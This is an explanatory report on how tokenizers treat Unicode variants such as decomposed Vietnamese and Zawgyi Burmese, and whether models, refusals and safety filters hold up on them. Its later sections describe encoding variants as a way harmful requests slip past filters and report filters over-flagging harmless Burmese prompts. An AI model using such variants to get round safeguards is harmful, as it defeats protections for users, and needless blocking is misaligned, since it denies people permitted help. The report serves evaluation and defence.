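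Hindi and Burmese have this problem even in standard spelling, because most of their vowel signs are marks. Van der Goot lists the patterns of the 180 byte-level tokenizers in the survey. At least 162 of these tokenizers group letters without their marks, and only four have a pattern that explicitly includes marks with letters.

Newer models may do better. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, lists the patterns for dozens of models in its source file *llama-vocab.cpp*. Qwen3.5's pattern keeps letters and marks together, and Gemma 4's cuts only at line breaks. With either pattern, a letter and its mark can become one token if the combination was frequent enough in the training text.

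### Three words in three tokenizers

Llama 3.2's tokenizer has no normalizer and separates marks from their letters. Qwen3's also separates them, but applies NFC first. GPT-4o's has no normalizer, but its splitting pattern keeps marks with their letters.

The number of tokens in a word depends on the tokenizer's list of merges, but there is at least one for each piece the pattern splits the word into and at most one for each byte. The table gives these limits for *Việt*, the Hindi word for "flood" and the Burmese name of Myanmar. They are calculations, not measured counts, and assume that each word stands alone.

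| Text | Bytes as typed | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Việt, ệ as one code point | 6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Việt, ê then dot | 7 | 2–7 | 1–6 | 1–7 |
| Việt, fully decomposed | 8 | 3–8 | 1–6 | 1–8 |
| बाढ़, ढ़ as one code point | 9 | 2–9 | 3–12 | 1–9 |
| बाढ़, ढ then nukta | 12 | 3–12 | 3–12 | 1–12 |
| မြန်မာနိုင်ငံ, standard Unicode | 39 | 8–39 | 8–39 | 1–39 |
| the same name in Zawgyi | 39 | 6–39 | 6–39 | 1–39 |

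For Vietnamese, Qwen3's limits are the same in all three rows because NFC converts every spelling to the first one before the tokenizer applies the pattern, so the tokens are identical. In Llama 3.2, the fully decomposed spelling takes at least three tokens, while the composed one could be a single token. GPT-4o could in principle encode each spelling as a single token, but that token would be different for each spelling.

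In the Hindi rows, Qwen3 gives both spellings of the word the same tokens, so whatever the model learns about the word applies to both. That probably matters more than saving a token, though Qwen3 needs at least three for a word that Llama 3.2 might represent with two. It needs more because NFC always separates the nukta, the dot under the last letter, and the pattern then cuts it off.

Tokenizers can cut text in stranger places than the table suggests. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer divides the nine code points of अग्निमीळे, the opening of the *Rigveda*, an ancient Sanskrit text in the same script as Hindi, into twelve tokens. It cuts the first letter, अ (bytes E0 A4 85), after the second byte, so neither token is a character by itself. Another token contains a whole vowel-cancelling sign and the first two bytes of the next letter.

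If a tokenizer cuts ढ़ in the same way, its two spellings begin with different tokens, because the single code point starts with the bytes E0 A5 and the two-part spelling starts with E0 A4.

### Why NFC does not help with Zawgyi

The pattern in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 divides the two versions of the Burmese name very differently:

| Piece | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1019 | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 |
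| 2 | U+103C U+1014 | U+1039 U+1019 |
| 3 | U+103A U+1019 | U+102C U+108F U+102D U+102F |
| 4 | U+102C U+1014 | U+1004 |
| 5 | U+102D U+102F | U+1039 U+1004 |
| 6 | U+1004 | U+1036 |
| 7 | U+103A U+1004 | |
| 8 | U+1036 | |

The two columns share only two pieces, the consonant U+1004 and the final dot U+1036. The third Zawgyi piece consists entirely of marks because Unicode defines U+108F, which Zawgyi uses for the shortened *n*, as a tone mark.

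Qwen3's NFC normalizer makes the Vietnamese spellings identical but changes neither version here, so the table is the same for Qwen3 as for Llama 3.2. GPT-4o's pattern keeps each version in one piece, but the pieces have different bytes and therefore different tokens.

Burmese text in Zawgyi won't necessarily take more tokens than the same text in standard Unicode. If the tokenizer's training text included many old Burmese web pages, the vocabulary may contain long Zawgyi tokens. Developers seldom publish how much of their Burmese text was in each encoding, so it is hard to predict which one takes fewer tokens. A low token count also wouldn't prove that the model understands Zawgyi, since developers may train the tokenizer and the model on different text.

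### How many tokenizers normalize

Van der Goot detected NFC in 242 of the 500 models and another normalization form in 9, but detected no form in the remaining half or so. Van der Goot checked each tokenizer's settings and tested its behaviour by encoding characters that normalization would change, decoding the tokens and comparing the result with each Unicode form. The behavioural test doesn't detect a form in tokenizers that delete accents, because their output doesn't match any of the forms.

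The figure of 242 overstates how many developers chose NFC independently, because many models reuse another model's tokenizer. The 500 models have only 255 distinct tokenizers. Download counts also favour models that appear in tutorials or are the default in popular software. The survey doesn't include chatbots available only through a company's website or app, because nobody can download them.

Altıntaş and colleagues list the form used by each of fourteen well-known tokenizers:

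| Unicode form | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| NFC | Qwen-3, Aya |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |
| none | ByT5, Phi-3, GPT-2, Comma, mBERT, Llama-3.2, Tekken, GPT-4o, BLOOM, Gemma-2 |

The fourteen tokenizers were chosen for their variety, so the two that use NFC are not a good estimate of how common it is. But the list shows that several large developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, have released tokenizers without Unicode normalization.

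A reasonable argument against normalization is that, as Van der Goot points out, the tokenizer can no longer reproduce the original text exactly. Suppose a folder contains two files named *Việt*, one composed and one decomposed. A coding assistant whose tokenizer applies NFC receives the same tokens for both names and can't tell which file the user means. Van der Goot suggests normalizing only part of the training text, so that the model learns to handle both forms.

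Some tokenizers remove more distinctions than any of the four forms. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes one that can remove accents and capitals for BERT, an older type of model that developers often use for classifiers. Removing accents merges every spelling of *Việt*, but it also turns *má* ("mother" in southern Vietnam), *mà* ("but") and *ma* ("ghost") into the same word.

Removing accents would make the Zawgyi and standard spellings of the Burmese word for "kill" identical. They differ only in the last sign, U+1039 or U+103A, and Unicode puts both in the category of marks that this step deletes. But the step would also delete many vowel signs, making different Burmese words identical, and it would not correct the order of the remaining signs.

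According to Altıntaş and colleagues, mBERT and XGLM replace or remove invisible zero-width characters, while most of the other tokenizers keep them as tokens. The older encoding of the Malayalam letter ൻ ends in one of these characters, a zero-width joiner. Removing the joiner leaves an ordinary *n* with a vowel-cancelling sign, which still differs from the letter's newer code point.

### Why working with bytes is not enough

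Some older tokenizers, such as mBERT's, can't represent a character missing from their vocabulary, so they replace any word containing it with an "unknown" token. If that happens to two different words, the model receives the same token for both. Tokenizers that start from bytes avoid this because, as Firestone and colleagues explain, 256 byte values are enough to represent any text.

ByT5, a Google model, takes this idea furthest. It has no splitting pattern or merges and gives each byte its own token. A composed ệ therefore takes three tokens and a fully decomposed one takes five. The two sequences have no byte in common, so ByT5 has to learn from examples that they are the same letter. The two spellings of ढ़ share only the byte E0, which is also the first byte of most other Hindi letters.

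A model can represent a character without having learned anything about it. Van der Goot took the first 10,000 characters of text in each of 1,742 combinations of language and script, and found only 8,739 of the 159,866 characters then in Unicode. A model may have learned all the bytes of a rare character from other characters and still have no useful information about that combination.

Zawgyi's bytes are familiar to a model trained mostly on standard text, but the model would misinterpret some of them. For example, it would read E1 80 BB as a medial y instead of a medial r.

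### When the software leaves out the normalizer

A model's developer can specify NFC, but the program that runs the model has to apply it. Hugging Face's library does this for Qwen3. In llama.cpp, the byte-pair encoding routine starts by splitting the text with the pattern, and the code from May 2026 has no NFC step before or after the split. According to a comment above the routine, its simplified Unicode handling "most likely does not work 100% correctly".

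The program normalizes text for some other types of tokenizer. *Improve BERT tokenization for accented characters and non-latin scripts* (iamlemec, 2024) added an NFD step for BERT models so that the program could strip accents. Unigram tokenizers, which choose the most probable way to divide a text instead of merging pairs, use a replacement table that comes with the model. Neither step applies to Qwen3.

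Qwen3 in llama.cpp splits the words as Llama 3.2 does in the table, unless something else normalizes the text first, which an application built on llama.cpp may well do. Without that step, the fully decomposed *Việt* takes at least three tokens instead of becoming the ordinary composed word. This conclusion comes from the source code, not from a test.

Leaving out NFC could harm Qwen3 more than a model trained without it. If Alibaba used the same tokenizer in training, NFC would have removed the single-code-point form of ढ़ (U+095D) from the training text. Without NFC, a Hindi message containing that code point would give the model a sequence it had never encountered, even though the letter is common and the message looks normal. Llama 3.2 does not apply NFC, so it may have learned both spellings.

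Splitting patterns can also differ between programs. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, llama.cpp includes the original pattern as a comment but uses a simplified version that leaves out marks. It uses the same version for MiniMax-M2, an open model from China. The simplified pattern cuts the fully decomposed *Việt* into three pieces and the standard Burmese name of Myanmar into eight, while the original keeps each in one piece. The change therefore affects ordinary Burmese text as well as unusual variants. The program can handle marks, since the same file includes them in its pattern for Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model.

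pkg.go.dev's *tokenizer* (2026) documents code from a version of Ollama, another program for running models locally. The only normalizer option it lists for byte-pair encoding concerns spaces, though the code may do more than the list shows. By contrast, a small Rust program on docs.rs defines all four Unicode normalization forms as possible normalizers, and the tokenizer documentation in Google's Open Se Cura project mentions NFC.

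A team that tests Qwen3 in Hugging Face's library should find the same refusal rate for composed and decomposed Vietnamese, apart from random variation, because the model receives the same tokens for both. That result might not hold for customers who run the model in llama.cpp. The team should therefore test the model in the program its customers will use, or at least check that both programs produce the same token IDs.

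Software can also merge strings that a tokenizer is designed to keep separate. *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, a 2024 GitHub bug report, describes a program written in Swift that crashed while running Gemma. Gemma's vocabulary had two tokens that looked like #, one of which contained an invisible character. The program apparently treated them as the same string and lost one.

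A vocabulary with two versions of é could cause the same trouble. *[Pitch] Unicode Normalization*, a proposal on Swift's forum, illustrates that the language treats the two as equal. In May 2026, Cuenca (2026) announced in *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte* a version of a Swift library that matches Hugging Face's tokenizers on complicated text, including Korean letters made of several code points.

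## How well language models read the variants

A model that receives different tokens for two spellings of *Việt* may still understand both if its training text contained enough of each. Published tests suggest that chat models handle familiar text fairly well when it is split into unusual tokens, and that models do worse with character sequences that were rare in their training text. None of the studies described here tested a model on the same questions in both Zawgyi and standard Burmese, or in both composed and decomposed Vietnamese, so they provide only indirect evidence about those variants.

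### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Released models differ in size and training text as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models, each with a different tokenizer, and kept everything else as similar as possible. Each model has about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian.

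The test questions are deliberately easy, such as naming the capital of France from four choices. Native speakers translated 40 of them and then altered the text as real users might. The relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative loss of 0.25.

| Change to the text | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| English in styled Unicode characters | 0.53 |
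| Chinese in Latin letters with tone marks | 0.49 |
| Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard | 0.43 |
| Persian with optional vowel marks | 0.41 |
| Persian with stray zero-width characters | 0.24 |
| English with look-alike letters from other scripts | 0.11 |
| Italian with the wrong accents | 0.10 |

The paper combines the Persian vowel marks and the Chinese tone marks into a single loss of 0.44 for optional diacritics (marks a writer may leave out). That is a large loss for such easy questions. The models answered 78% of the original Persian questions correctly on average, so a loss of 0.41 brings them down to about 46%. Guessing would give 25%.

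But this experiment doesn't compare composed with decomposed letters. Adding a vowel mark to a Persian word adds information that most writers omit, while decomposing ệ doesn't change the letter the reader sees. The Chinese result is even less comparable. Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks lost 0.60, so most of the 0.49 probably comes from giving up Chinese characters, and the marks may have helped. The experiment also includes no Burmese, Vietnamese or Indic languages.

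The Persian result is still informative, because the vowel marks are separate code points that seldom appear in ordinary text. They break up familiar tokens, as the separate marks in decomposed Vietnamese can. But the model with ByT5's tokenizer, which has no merged tokens to break, lost 0.42, about the same as the others, so broken tokens can't be the whole explanation. It probably also matters that the marks are rare in the training text.

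Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard comes closest to the look-alike spellings that normalization doesn't change. The keyboard produces the Arabic yeh and kaf, but it may lack Persian letters such as پ (*p*), and replacing one of those with another letter makes a visible misspelling. The paper doesn't list the letters that changed, so the loss of 0.43 may overstate the effect of look-alikes. The English look-alikes caused a much smaller loss, perhaps because the models had trained on more English and could identify a word from its unchanged letters.

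### What normalization repaired

The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 0.11 on styled Unicode characters, against an average loss of 0.53. Its normalizer applies NFKC, so the model received many of these characters as plain letters. The advantage disappeared for styles that NFKC doesn't convert. On English letters with extra accents, the model lost 0.63, against an average of 0.60.

NFC made no obvious difference to how well the models read text with optional marks. The models with the Qwen3 and Aya tokenizers, which both apply NFC, lost 0.42 and 0.46. This is unsurprising, since NFC doesn't remove Persian vowel marks. It would presumably have helped a great deal with decomposed Vietnamese.

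The ranking of the tokenizers in this category is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers retrained the model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer from different random starting values, its loss on optional marks ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. The losses for most of the 14 tokenizers differ by no more than that.

### Whether larger models do better

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer:

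| Parameters | Accuracy on original questions | Average loss, all changes | Loss on optional marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 87% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 93% | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The larger models were more accurate than the smaller ones, but they lost almost as large a share of their accuracy on unusual text. The researchers conclude that the tokenizer's design matters more for robustness than the model's size or the length of its training.

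The experiment supports this for size, but less strongly for training. Released models, which had trained on far more text, lost an average of 0.31 on optional marks and 0.46 on styled characters. These averages somewhat understate the problem, because a model that can barely answer the original questions has little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost only 0.05 on optional marks, but it had answered just 40% of the original Persian questions correctly. Among models with better Persian, Qwen3-14B-Base lost 0.23 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.47. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may read the variants much better.

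### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. It might have a single token for *cat* and also tokens for *c*, *a*, *t* and *at*. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, replaced the usual tokens with random smaller ones, or with one token per character, and ran three chat models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of their normal performance that the models kept:

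| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These are good results for token sequences that probably never appeared in the models' training. The three models are about the same size, and those that scored higher on normal text also kept more of their performance, so training seems to matter. Performance generally fell as the tokens got shorter, but shorter tokens sometimes helped. With one token per character, the Llama model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

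This test is closer to decomposed Vietnamese in one respect, since the fully decomposed *Việt* may also reach a model as a string of short tokens. But Zheng and colleagues never changed the code points. Their models read the letters of ordinary English words, which are very common in training text, whereas the combining marks in decomposed Vietnamese may be rare. Decomposed Vietnamese is therefore probably somewhat harder to read than these figures suggest. The figures are of very little use for judging how well models read Zawgyi, where the code points themselves have different meanings.

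The study also shows that a model can interpret a question and still give a useless reply. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, produced near-nonsense when the question was split into single characters. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear", though parts of the reply related to the request. The researchers think the unusual tokens resemble misspellings, and a base model continues in the same style. Chat models have learned to treat the user's message and their own reply as separate turns, so they can answer a badly spelled message in normal prose.

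The 14 tokenizer models are all base models, but their test avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead of asking for free text. Chat training made little difference on that test, where Llama-3.1-8B had an average loss of 0.19 both with and without it. So the fluent replies of chat models may make them seem better at understanding unusual text, compared with base models, than they are.

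### Learning an unusual encoding

Some encodings may be harder for a model to learn. In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) trained small models from scratch on 38 combinations of language and encoding, covering Korean, Chinese, Tamil and Georgian. Each model had about 120 million parameters, and all the models for a language trained once on the same text, up to about 6 billion characters. They then measured how well each model predicted the characters of new sentences.

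Korean syllables have composed and decomposed forms. The syllable 강 (*gang*) is the single code point U+AC15, and NFD splits it into three letters, *g*, *a* and *ng*. Shorter encodings generally did better in Korean and Chinese, but the best Korean encoding was a decomposed one that wrote every syllable as exactly three symbols, with a blank where there was no final consonant. A version without the blank, which divides syllables just as NFD does, did about as well as expected for its length.

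Both versions differ somewhat from decomposed Korean in a real file, because the researchers gave each letter one symbol from a small custom set, while UTF-8 uses three bytes for each letter. Even so, splitting syllables into letters did not in itself make Korean hard to learn.

For Tamil and Georgian, the choice of encoding made no significant difference to how well the models predicted characters, even though the longest Tamil encoding used roughly eight times as many symbols as the shortest for the same text. Jang and colleagues suggest that length matters more in Korean and Chinese because each character carries more information, a whole syllable in Korean and usually a meaningful part of a word in Chinese.

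These results suggest that a model can learn even an awkward encoding if its training text uses that encoding consistently. Models would then struggle with a variant mostly because it was rare in training, or because the user's message is encoded differently from the training text. This is an inference, because the study never tested a model on an encoding it hadn't trained on. The models were also very small, and the study measured how well they predicted characters, not how well they answered questions.

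Zawgyi would be harder to learn than these encodings because its spelling is less consistent. A model trained on both Zawgyi and standard Burmese also has to tell them apart. Google's detector does this with simple statistics, so a language model should be able to learn to do it from enough examples.

### How much Zawgyi models train on

At least one widely used collection of training text, CC-100, contained more Zawgyi than standard Burmese. Facebook's researchers built it from web pages to train XLM-R, a model that developers often adapt into classifiers. Hugging Face lists separate files for the two encodings, and *ERNIE-Code* (2022), which describes a model for text and computer code, counts their pages separately. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, has two rows both labelled "Burmese", and the larger is almost certainly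 Zawgyi because the proportions match.

| Source | Standard Burmese | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, file size | 46 MB | 178 MB |
| *ERNIE-Code*, pages | 220,000 | 880,000 |
| XLM-R paper, amount of text | 0.4 GiB | 1.6 GiB |

By each measure, about 80% of the Burmese text was in Zawgyi. The three rows describe the same collection, so they aren't independent samples of the web. According to *Sailor* (2024), a paper on language models for South-East Asia, CC-100 comes from web crawls made between January and December 2018. That was before Myanmar's switch to Unicode, so Zawgyi's share in newer crawls is probably lower.

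XLM-R may read Zawgyi at least as well as standard Unicode Burmese. A classifier built from it with labelled examples only in standard Burmese might still do worse on Zawgyi, because XLM-R's original training doesn't guarantee that the two encodings of a word have similar internal representations.

Other teams converted the Zawgyi before training. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) describes a translation system whose developers collected about 28 million lines of web text in Burmese. They found both encodings in it and used Google's library to convert the Zawgyi, one document at a time.

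*MADLAD-400* (2023), which presents a collection covering 419 languages, reports that an inspection of the data found signs standing apart from the consonants they should have attached to in many Asian scripts. Removing stray spaces fixed some of these errors, but they persisted in Burmese and Mon because a large fraction of the Myanmar-script text was in Zawgyi. The researchers then converted every document that a detector rated more than 50% likely to be Zawgyi. Google's library recommends a much higher threshold of 95% for automatic conversion, though a long document in a single encoding will usually score close to 0% or 100%.

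Conversion is generally good for a model's Burmese. With the proportions in CC-100, it would give the model nearly five times as much standard Burmese to learn from. But it also removes the examples that could have taught the model to read Zawgyi, so users who type in Zawgyi may get worse answers unless the service converts their messages too. Some Zawgyi probably remains in uncleaned collections. Htet and Dras warn that raw datasets may still contain Burmese in non-Unicode encodings.

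Two models that are equally good at standard Burmese could therefore differ greatly in Zawgyi, depending on how their developers treated old web pages.

### The level in standard Burmese

Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026), in *BURMESE-SAN*, tested dozens of models on seven tasks in Burmese, including translation, answering questions about a text and recognising hate speech. Native speakers checked or rewrote the 3,920 examples. The overall scores run from 0 to 100 and allow for what a model could get by guessing:

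| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.35 |
| GPT-5 | 66.46 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking, 235 billion parameters | 66.39 |
| GPT-4o | 51.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.49 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 42.46 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 23.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8.45 |

The best models were clearly useful in Burmese, while some popular small ones could barely handle it. Models improved quickly between generations, with GPT-5 scoring about 15 points higher than GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick more than doubling the score of Llama 3.3. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 probably do better.

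Aung and colleagues put the gap between commercial models and those anyone can download at 17.67 points. That figure leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Including Qwen 3 Thinking shrinks the gap to about 6 points. The table above omits Anthropic's Claude models because their published scores look faulty. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scores 87.52 for translation but exactly 0 for answering questions.

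The benchmark measures ability in standard Burmese and doesn't compare it with Zawgyi. For the sentiment classification task, the researchers normalized the Unicode and fixed the order of misplaced characters, which removed some of the variation that a real service would receive. They kept distorted spellings in the hate speech examples because people use them to avoid detection, but they don't report a separate score for those examples.

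A model that scores 8 on the benchmark in standard Burmese will probably read Zawgyi poorly too, unless its training text was mostly Zawgyi. A score of 70 doesn't show whether a model can read Zawgyi. The model might have learned Zawgyi from old web pages, might decode it by reasoning about the code points, or might treat it as badly damaged Burmese and guess.

### Testing the variants directly

Published tests of current models on Zawgyi are hard to find, although the benchmark makes one fairly easy to run. A researcher could convert its examples to Zawgyi, convert them back to check that nothing had changed, and give a model both versions. If the model's score fell from 66 to 60, it would be reading Zawgyi nearly as well as standard Burmese. If the score fell close to 0, any refusals in Zawgyi would be weak evidence about the model's safety training.

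It would be best to run the test twice, first with the instructions in standard Unicode and only the examples in Zawgyi, and then with everything in Zawgyi. The first version better isolates how well the model reads the examples, because in the second it may fail only because it can't read the instructions. The second is closer to what a person with an old phone would send. The researcher should also record which encoding the model uses in its replies, because a reply in standard Unicode would appear jumbled on that phone.

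The same design works for Vietnamese, with NFC and NFD versions of each question, as long as nothing normalizes the text before it reaches the model.

Converted examples would probably be easier for models to read than real Zawgyi, because a converter spells a word the same way every time, while people typed it in several ways. A thorough test would therefore also need old posts that people originally wrote in Zawgyi.

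## Whether refusals and safety filters carry over to the variants

There seems to be no published comparison of how often a language model refuses the same harmful requests in Zawgyi and in standard Burmese, or in composed and decomposed Vietnamese. Safety benchmarks cover both languages, and some filters perform so badly in standard Burmese that the encoding hardly matters. The closest evidence about variants comes from studies of Bengali and other Indian languages, in which models handle text typed in Latin letters less safely than text in the native script.

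### Four cases

A chatbot often has two defences, a filter and the model's own safety training. What happens to a message depends on whether the filter and the model can read it:

| Who can read the variant | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| model and filter | the filter blocks it or the model refuses | the model answers |
| model only | it passes the filter, and only safety training can stop it | the model answers, unless the filter misreads the request |
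| filter only | the filter blocks it | the user gets a useless reply |
| neither | it passes the filter, but the reply is useless | the user gets a useless reply, or none if the filter misreads the request |

The dangerous case is when only the model can read the variant. This is probably also the most common mismatch, because a filter has to check every message and is often a smaller, cheaper program than the model. A developer could create the "filter only" case by converting text for the filter but sending the original to the model.

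A filter that can't process a variant correctly may still block it. It might match a harmless Zawgyi word to a banned word in standard Unicode Burmese, or flag all unfamiliar text. Such blocking does the most harm when the model could have answered well.

### What each kind of filter needs

A keyword filter catches a word only if the message and the list encode it with the same code points. Normalizing both is enough for Vietnamese, but for Burmese the filter also has to convert Zawgyi text to Unicode or include separate Zawgyi entries.

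A subword classifier takes tokens as input, so if its tokenizer doesn't merge the two variants, it has to learn both from examples. Work on deliberately disguised text suggests how much those examples matter. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that one classifier's F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 95 to 54 on disguised text but reached 90 after the classifier was trained on it.

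Character-level classifiers can make partial matches, but many of them look for short sequences, such as pairs of neighbouring characters, which are less likely to match than single characters. The two encodings of the Burmese name for Myanmar share nine of their thirteen code points but only four of their twelve pairs. Of the three pairs in composed *Việt*, only the first, *Vi*, also occurs in the fully decomposed form. Bytes overlap more, but this helps little because every Burmese code point from U+1000 to U+103F begins with the same two bytes, E1 80.

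A model-based filter is a language model that developers have instructed or retrained to judge messages. It can use what the original model learned about a variant, but it must also apply its safety training to that variant. For *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) retrained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 on safety examples in ten Indian languages and English. They report that the retrained model also worked in six languages absent from those examples, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit.

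That is encouraging, because it shows a filter can work beyond its labelled examples. But those three languages are usually written in the same script as Hindi, and Gemma had probably seen some of each already. The training examples came from Google Translate, which probably uses the same code points for a given Hindi letter every time. Gemma 3's tokenizer doesn't apply NFC, so a user who types ढ़ with the other code points may send the filter tokens that were rare or absent in its safety training.

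### How an average hides a gap

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter catches. If p is the share of harmful messages written in the variant, then

overall recall = (1 − p) · r_standard + p · r_variant

where r_standard and r_variant are the filter's recall on each form. Suppose that 5% of harmful messages are in Zawgyi, and that the filter catches 90% of those in standard Burmese and 20% of those in Zawgyi. With 10,000 harmful messages, these hypothetical rates give:

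| Encoding | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard Unicode | 9,500 | 8,550 | 950 |
| Zawgyi | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| both | 10,000 | 8,650 | 1,350 |

The 5% of messages in Zawgyi account for 30% of the filter's misses, but the overall recall of 86.5% makes the filter look only slightly worse.

The share p can also change while the filter stays the same. If people discover that Zawgyi gets past the filter, and half of all harmful messages are soon written in it, overall recall falls to 55%.

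Ordinary test sets are unlikely to reveal the problem. If the developers normalize or convert the test data first, p is zero and the result is r_standard. If they don't, and p is 5%, a test with 350 harmful messages would contain only 17 or 18 in Zawgyi. Calculating r_variant from overall recall doesn't help much either, because it means dividing by p, which at 5% turns an error of one percentage point in overall recall into an error of 20 points in r_variant. The only good way to find r_variant is to test the variant separately.

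### Safety results in Burmese, Vietnamese and Tamil

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested about 20 filters in English and seven South-East Asian languages. One part of the benchmark has 600 prompts from English safety datasets, 349 of them harmful. Native speakers edited Google's machine translations of these prompts into each language.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each filter flagged, followed by the share of harmless prompts it flagged by mistake. The first figure in each pair is calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

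| Filter | English | Vietnamese | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% / 5% | 41% / 3% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 73% / 12% | 65% / 11% | 27% / 8% | 10% / 2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 79% / 12% | 74% / 12% | 69% / 11% | 57% / 11% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97% / 44% | 97% / 52% | 96% / 63% | 97% / 71% |

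OpenAI's filter flagged none of the harmful prompts in Burmese, and a lower threshold would hardly have helped. Its AUPRC, a score for how well a filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds, was 58.3 in Burmese. Random ranking would score about 58.2, because 58.2% of the prompts are harmful. Google's ShieldGemma 2B flagged only about 4% of the harmful Burmese prompts, but its AUPRC was 74.0, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

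The researchers instructed Gemma 3, a general chat model, to act as a filter. It caught nearly all the harmful Burmese prompts, but it also flagged 71% of the harmless ones and so would have blocked them. Recall doesn't count these false alarms, so by recall alone Burmese would look as safe as English.

Newer filters do better. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained three filters on about 870,000 examples per language, which a language model wrote to reflect local customs and laws. On the 600-prompt test, the largest had an AUPRC of 95.9 in English and an average of 93.6 in the other seven languages, compared with 93.9 and 90.4 for the larger Llama Guard 3. But most of the low-quality training examples that native speakers found were in Burmese.

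General models are also improving at Burmese hate speech tasks. On one with 400 posts, Aung and colleagues report scores, adjusted for guessing, of 52 for GPT-4o, 60 for GPT-5 and 69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether the models themselves refuse

A weak filter matters less if the model refuses on its own. The South-East Asian benchmark also measured how often chat models' replies were safe. GPT-4.1's replies were safe 98.9% of the time in English and 98.4% in the other languages, while the rate for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 90.9% to 83.6%. So a company's model may reply safely in languages where its filter performs poorly.

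These figures are probably too favourable, particularly for Burmese. They include replies to harmless prompts, which are easy to get right. The researchers also used the larger Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. Their own tests imply that it recognises only about 44% of harmful replies in Burmese, against 73% in English, so it would often have counted harmful Burmese replies as safe.

Other studies find larger gaps. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested ten models in 12 Indian languages, concludes that safety training in English does not carry over reliably to these languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text but only 43.9% in languages with little.

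The second study also examined the models' internal activity. In well-covered languages, a particular pattern of activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing it makes the model refuse less. The same pattern often separated the two in the other languages, though its values were smaller. The information needed for a refusal was apparently present in the models, but they still answered the harmful requests.

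If this also happens with variants, teaching a model to read Zawgyi won't be enough to make it refuse harmful requests in Zawgyi. The study compared languages, not encodings, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to treat comprehension as evidence of safety.

### The same language in two forms

None of these benchmarks appears to compare two encodings of one language. Translation software and language models usually produce a single form, so the data may contain few variants. Human editors could have introduced some by typing on different keyboards, which anyone could check in the published Vietnamese prompts.

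Researchers who build hate speech classifiers encounter the variants but merge them before training. *VAIS Hate Speech Detection System* (2019) describes Vietnamese data from several sources in several encodings, which the developers converted to a single encoding for both training and use. *SyntaxMind at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2026) describes a Bengali classifier whose developers applied NFC, then a Bengali normalizer that also removes optional joiners. Merging the variants is sensible engineering, but it leaves unknown how the classifiers would have performed on the original text.

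The same is true in Burmese. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* describes 5,646 Facebook posts, about 225 of them hateful. The researchers found the posts by searching for 158 hateful terms, and converted the Zawgyi text afterwards, before training. If they searched in only one encoding, posts in the other would be under-represented. The best classifier had a recall of 0.92 with oversampling, which usually means repeating the rarer examples, and 0.63 without it. These figures seem to average the hateful and harmless classes, so a classifier that never flagged anything would probably score 0.50.

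*BanglaShield* (2026), the closest thing to a direct comparison, tested six language models as classifiers on Bengali prompts written in the Bengali script and in Latin letters. The models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in the Bengali script and 63.4% in Latin letters. One model, Command A+, labelled 87.8% of the unsafe prompts in Latin letters as safe. The opposite error was rare in the Bengali script, where the models flagged only 0.8% of safe prompts as unsafe.

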